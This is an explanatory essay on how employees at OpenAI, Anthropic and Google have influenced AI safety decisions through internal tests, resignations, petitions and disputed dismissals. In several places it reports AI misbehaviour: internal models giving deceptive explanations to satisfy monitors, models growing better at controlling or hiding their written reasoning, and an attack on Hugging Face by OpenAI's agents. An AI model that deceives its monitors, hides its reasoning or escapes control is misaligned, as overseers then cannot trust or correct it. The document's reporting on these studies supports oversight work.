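Requiring such an argument also shifts the burden of proof. James, an intern at a social media company, had to show that slowing users down would make more money than leaving the product alone. Under OpenAI's requirements, the people who want to give a model more freedom must provide evidence that doing so is safe, and an employee with doubts may only need to point out a gap in that evidence.

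How much this helps depends on who judges the case. OpenAI says its safety group "may" review these decisions and the board committee can oversee them. In August, the company said it would rewrite the framework that lets its leaders reject the group's advice.

One of the new requirements is close to a worry that staff have expressed. OpenAI tests "monitorability", or how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Six days after OpenAI published its requirements, Axios reported that people at OpenAI and Anthropic were worried about models that conceal their reasoning, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. According to Daily Sabah, the most advanced internal models reportedly gave deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

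OpenAI's researchers may have argued for monitorability tests long before either publication. But the company was also studying monitorability as ordinary research, and recent incidents had shown why it mattered. The public record doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Anthropic's delayed pretraining

In its main delay of 2026, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the initial stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. By the company's account, the delay did not follow a failed test. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, announced it on 30 November and wrote that no specific incident or concern had caused it, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press article. He added that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with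 its progress by January.

The company had raised the safety and security standards it must meet before pretraining. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. It was also changing its reinforcement learning environments and pretraining data to improve alignment. Before adopting an important new training method, it would assess the method's effect on safety and monitorability. These changes could affect what the next model learns, whereas tighter security mainly makes the model harder to steal.

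Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic had separately postponed the general release of some advanced models because they did not meet its standards, and had limited internal use of one model while testing continued. These decisions are closer to a test that can stop a release than the pretraining delay is. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, says the releases were on hold until filters against misuse improved. If so, the obstacle may have been the safeguards around those models more than what Anthropic had trained the models to do.

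Anthropic still released other models, announcing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. It also began experimenting with a 14-day wait before using a newly trained frontier model to help develop more capable ones. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the wait is meant to help prevent AI systems from improving their successors without human involvement. Tech Trenches points out that safety work is exempt and that Anthropic itself decides what qualifies.

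Amodei had relied on his own judgement before, in the summer of 2022, when he held back the first Claude for more internal testing. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* quotes him as saying that the delay was probably right but "not totally clear-cut". A chief executive can delay a release without a test result or a threshold, but an employee with the same doubts has to persuade someone else, and a test can help.

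It is unclear whether staff persuaded Amodei in 2026. His announcement came six days after the Axios report on internal worries, but that report cannot have caused the delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed it. According to Tech Trenches, the company told investors in a filing on 26 October that the delay would be more than a month. Employees may have pressed for it privately before then. However, Anthropic said in the filing that the reason was to protect the model from theft, which fits less well with concerns about how the model behaves.

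### Checking companies' own reports

Outsiders never saw Anthropic's original training date and can't independently confirm when training begins. *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that the company did delay something, because a false statement to investors in its filing would carry legal risk. The filing is therefore better evidence of a delay than a blog post alone would be, but it is poor evidence of whether the delay made the next model safer.

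In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes requirements for testing and risk reports but doubts that they have "teeth". He argues that a company could satisfy the wording of a requirement while ignoring its purpose. For example, managers could move a limit after seeing the test score. Publishing the limit before the test and reporting how many versions failed before one passed would each make that harder.

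In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, wrote that checking models for hidden faults was "starting to get really hard". Axios reports that he called for new techniques, such as examining a model's internal workings. His warning is a staff concern about release tests, because even a well-meaning company can release a faulty model if its tests miss the faults.

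Independent evaluators can check part of a company's case. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the method behind an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic also let METR review internal data and interview staff for a study of how quickly its AI development was speeding up. Similar interviews about a launch could show whether employees had objected to a model that passed its tests. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, but Mowshowitz reports that neither has fully provided it, partly to protect their intellectual property.

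## Resignations, dismissals and open letters

An employee whose concerns go unaddressed inside a company can resign, sign an open letter or take the matter to outsiders. These acts are easier to study than internal objections because the date and the names of those involved are usually known. Researchers can also see fairly easily whether the company then changed a contract or a policy, but a change to a model is harder to detect and even harder to trace to a former employee.

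### Earlier protests at Google and OpenAI

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used the company's software to help analyse drone footage. They asked Google to cancel the project and adopt a policy against building warfare technology. About a dozen resigned. That June, Google told staff it would let the contract expire the following year, and a week later it published AI principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. The timing and the close match with the employees' demands make this a strong case of staff influence.

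Google removed the pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, citing global competition for leadership in AI. The protest had limited what Google would build for some years, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors and still got the system.

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, left in December 2020 after managers asked her to withdraw a paper or remove the names of Google's staff from it. The paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, warned that large language models absorb biases from their training text and can mislead people with fluent but unreliable writing. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said the company had fired her. More than 2,000 colleagues signed a protest letter. Google changed how it reviewed research and handled sensitive departures, but no public record connects her objections to a change in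 any of its models.

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. The team studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and complained that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI broke up the team. Within two weeks, the company's board created a Safety and Security Committee, which increased formal oversight of safety but did not restore the team.

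In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They made four demands of AI companies, and the companies have met them to varying degrees.

| Demand | What companies have adopted since |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no loss of earned pay for making it | OpenAI dropped most such terms; Anthropic rules them out for safety concerns |
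| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind accept anonymous reports, but mostly through their own staff |
| A culture in which staff can discuss risks openly while protecting trade secrets | Companies say they have one, which is hard to verify |
| No retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | No AI company is known to have promised this; EU law protects such disclosures in limited circumstances |

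None of the four demands concerned how a company trains its models. Companies could have accepted them all without changing any model, although staff would then have found it easier to argue for a change.

### Resignations in 2026

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 over advertising in ChatGPT. In a newspaper essay quoted in Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*, she argued that users had given the chatbot an "archive of human candor" about their health, relationships and careers. Advertising gives a company a reason to keep people talking, and she feared that OpenAI would optimise for engagement, as Facebook had, and make users more dependent on ChatGPT.

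Her concern is a prediction about what a system might be trained to pursue, and she did not identify a fault in an existing model. Advertising could affect training gradually, for example if managers set higher targets for daily use and researchers then chose reward signals that helped meet them. No public evidence shows that OpenAI changed its advertising plans or its training in response to her resignation.

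Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic and was first author of the company's 2023 study of sycophancy, resigned the same week. He wrote that "the world is in peril" and suggested that it was hard to let values govern actions. His earlier research had given other developers ways to measure sycophancy, but his letter contained little that the company could act on.

Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, resigned in September and accused both companies of playing with people's lives, according to Mediafax, a Romanian news agency relaying AFP. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* (Free Press Journal) reports that he did not want to take part in a race to build self-improving AI. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that several colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly endorsed his concerns.

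That same month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development and promised to let outside evaluators check the company's safety work. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September. Coxon may have added to the pressure on both men, but his resignation and their promises also had a common cause in the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the attack had contributed to his decision to leave and had alarmed politicians and the public.

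David Robinson resigned from OpenAI around the start of October, saying that its culture for handling risk was inadequate. No design change is known to have followed his resignation, and it is difficult to link a complaint about culture to a particular design change.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" petition

In July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to pace the development of AI. In a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed it. She guessed that the signatories made up 8% to 10% of all staff at the leading companies. OpenAI employees accounted for 394 of the signatures, or about 28%.

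The 394 people who signed the petition, a tenth of OpenAI's workforce, are too many for the company to treat as a handful of dissidents, and it could not easily replace them all. The petition doesn't show what the other employees think. Some may have agreed but feared the consequences of signing, and others may have disagreed or not cared.

Amodei and Altman both endorsed the general aim and called for slower development, and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with Amodei. The Trump administration opposed a slowdown and did not do what the petition asked. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta also opposed a slowdown. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September relies mainly on the industry regulating itself, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

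The companies have since slowed some of their work, but it is unclear whether the petition was a cause. OpenAI paused training after security incidents. Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next model is closer to what the petition requested, and it came after both the petition and Amodei's call for restraint, but he said that no specific concern had caused it. The petition may have made such delays easier to defend inside the companies. It did not specify a change to a model, so even full compliance would have given safety work more time without determining what that work was.

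### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed the safety researchers Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had let into its offices to examine the attack. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct. *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* (Financial Express) quotes a public note of 9 October in which OpenAI's research leaders said that the breach went beyond what the researchers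 had described, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They gave no details, saying that OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that they had acted within their jobs and the company's norms, and that policies for the Hugging Face investigation were still being developed while they worked on it. They also denied being the source of a September article in The Information about a technique that might make models harder to monitor.

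Korbak and Balesni described different reasons for their dismissals. Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally that the problem was how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job", as quoted in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was really dismissed for spending months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models. Balesni said the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denied this, and wrote that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

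In Wang's case, the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the executive had given her access for recruiting, and the IT department had failed to remove it after she asked. She clicked on a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI may know of serious breaches that it cannot describe without revealing confidential information or inviting a lawsuit, but the researchers cannot respond to accusations they have not been told about. Both sides could be partly right if the three broke rules that OpenAI enforced less strictly against people who had not criticised it. The best evidence on that would be how the company treated other employees who shared similar material with evaluators, but that information is not public.

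OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner says the company used the leak allegation as a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. The earlier case explains why many outsiders doubted OpenAI's account in 2026, but it is not evidence of what Korbak, Wang and Balesni did.

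Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could discourage others from speaking up. Wang described the message to her former colleagues as "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". Morrison and Milliken's theory predicts this effect, but it's hard to measure because a researcher who decides not to contact METR leaves no record.

### Whether OpenAI changed its training

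The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models, and support open discussion between its researchers and outside safety groups. According to Mediafax, a research manager replied in an internal note that he fully agreed with them and that it was extremely important to check step by step how models reach a decision.

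The second recommendation is the most directly relevant to training. It concerns the "chain of thought", the written reasoning that monitors check for signs of cheating or deception. Korbak and colleagues wrote that as long as companies rely on monitoring for safety, they should not go ahead with developments that make models even harder to monitor. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had acknowledged in early September that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

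On 10 November OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), a study of what makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor. The study could not measure monitorability directly across all of training, so it used two substitutes. The first was how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, because a monitor then has less to read. The second was how well the model can control what it writes in its reasoning, which could help it hide something.

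Models that predicted text better after pretraining could do more without written reasoning, and some architectural changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its reasoning. The researchers acknowledged that both measures were imperfect, but concluded that models would become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they became more intelligent.

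Korbak is listed as a co-author, with a note that he did the work while at OpenAI. His dismissal therefore did not prevent the research from being published, and the results support the warning he had been giving. The study explains a problem, but it does not report that OpenAI has stopped using any of the training methods that contribute to it.

On 22 November, Pachocki went further in a post reported in Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, proposing that companies agree not to train beyond common limits until they could understand and monitor AI better. The limits would rest partly on "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, compared with 8 for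 a model that always gave it a probability of one in eight.

A limit on perplexity would address one of the causes in the study, since a model with lower perplexity can do more without written reasoning. It would not by itself address the effects of reinforcement learning or training on other models' text, which may be why Pachocki also wanted other measurements. He did not say what the first limit should be or when it should begin.

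The proposal resembles the work Balesni had been doing on agreements between companies to keep models monitorable. The researchers may have influenced it, as they had discussed this work with board members and executives before OpenAI dismissed them. But before they wrote their letter, Pachocki had said publicly that he wanted to prevent a race towards models nobody could monitor, so the letter may have reinforced a view he already held.

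In its reply to the letter, OpenAI agreed that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment", including from OpenAI, but it did not promise to avoid a useful training method if its competitors adopted it. OpenAI has since added monitorability tests to its safety requirements, but no change to a training practice is publicly known to have resulted from the dismissals or the letter.

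### Access for outside assessors

The researchers' first recommendation was easier to check. Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced pilots with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which studies deceptive behaviour in AI) and Goodfire (which examines models' internal workings).

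The pilots give outsiders access to evidence that the public never sees. Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months and examine whether training has encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers find and correct faults during training, so its work can affect system design most directly.

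Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They also intend to do a longer assessment together in early 2027, which would cover how test results affect decisions to release a model. That could help show whether a failed test stops a launch, as OpenAI has promised.

The terms are much less favourable to employees who want to raise a concern. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who distrusts the company's own channels therefore can't confide in Apollo without OpenAI knowing. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor had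 access to the company's Slack. The testers who worried about sycophancy in April 2025 had discussed it there, so assessors working under these terms could have missed that warning too.

Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, as Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that their access fell well short of Altman's pledge. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, made a similar criticism in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that there were no established standards for such assessments, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

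The dismissals may have made OpenAI more cautious about what its staff share, but they can't be the only reason for the narrow terms. Balesni recalled that outside evaluators were already negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. The letter does not deserve much credit for the pilots, since Altman had made his promise before the researchers lost their jobs. OpenAI linked the assessments to its commitments under the White House accord. California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, citing 80 incidents in which the company had lost control of its systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

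### Staff divided over unreleased models

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees no longer believed the two companies could safely release their most advanced models. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to keep new models inside the companies or stop training them altogether.

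Keeping a model inside the company would protect the public from misuse by customers, but it would offer less protection against a model that escapes control during a test. The models behind the Hugging Face attack were still unreleased. Anthropic made a similar point to Axios, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It said that its responsibility began in training, that it might slow down even if doing so had downsides, and that it had already delayed pretraining for a recent model. OpenAI pointed to its new safety requirements, which could slow its releases.

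These replies addressed the employees' worry about safety but not their suspicion that executives would put profit first. Several employees told Mills that their leaders no longer understood how serious the risks were. Anonymous sources are poor evidence of how common that opinion is, especially since some of the people she interviewed worked outside the companies. The interviews do suggest that the October dismissals had not silenced everyone, at least when reporters promised anonymity.

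By early December, neither company was known to have agreed to stop training new models or to keep its most advanced models permanently in-house.

### Effects on contracts, policies, releases and models

Public dissent has most clearly affected contracts and company policies. Google dropped the Maven contract, and OpenAI withdrew the terms that had threatened former employees' equity. Staff also say they helped persuade OpenAI to stop resisting state regulation. The company has since supported a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California, and its president, Greg Brockman, cancelled a planned $25 million donation to a political group that some researchers had criticised.

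OpenAI told Curi that its policy positions depended mainly on how quickly its technology was advancing. Political opposition to AI had also made some regulation look inevitable, which gave companies a reason to try to shape it. Staff influence is still a plausible factor, because the researchers had objected to the political group before Brockman changed his mind.

| Area | Clearest change after public dissent | Evidence that dissent caused it | Limits |
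|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Google let the Maven contract expire; OpenAI changed its exit terms | Strong | Other contractors continued Maven |
| Company policy | Google's weapons pledge; OpenAI's support for state bills | Strong for the pledge, moderate for the bills | Google withdrew the pledge in 2025 |
| Release timing | No clear case; Anthropic delayed pretraining and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | Weak | Test results, security and internal objections offer other explanations |
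| Model behaviour | None known | None | Training changes are rarely public |

Open letters and resignations put pressure on executives, who can sign or cancel a contract themselves but can't change a model's behaviour so directly. Somebody has to work out which part of the training caused the problem and find an alternative that doesn't make the model worse, and the people best able to do this may have just left.

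### Whether leaving helps

Employees who leave can weaken their side of an internal argument. If eight members of a 20-person team oppose a training method and four of them resign, the opponents' share falls from 40% to 25%, and the company may fill the vacancies with people who have no objection. When OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, it removed three people from its internal debates and also lost Korbak's help in finding out why Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor.

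After staff resign in protest, managers may listen more carefully to the remaining opponents if they fear losing them too. Leading AI researchers are scarce, and some have been offered hundreds of millions of dollars in pay. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to retain these researchers. Hirschman's theory predicts this effect, but the effect depends on how many people seem ready to follow. At Google in 2018, a dozen resignations came with thousands of signatures from employees who still worked there. Coxon's departure likewise carried more weight because colleagues at Anthropic supported him publicly. Hitzig's essay had no comparable public support from those at OpenAI.

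On this evidence, resigning alone is a poor way to change a particular model. Resignation works better as a threat, or as a signal to colleagues who stay and can continue the argument. A researcher can also take an idea to a competitor, as Leike did when he left OpenAI for Anthropic to continue working on controlling advanced AI. He probably lost influence over OpenAI's models but gained a chance to affect Anthropic's.
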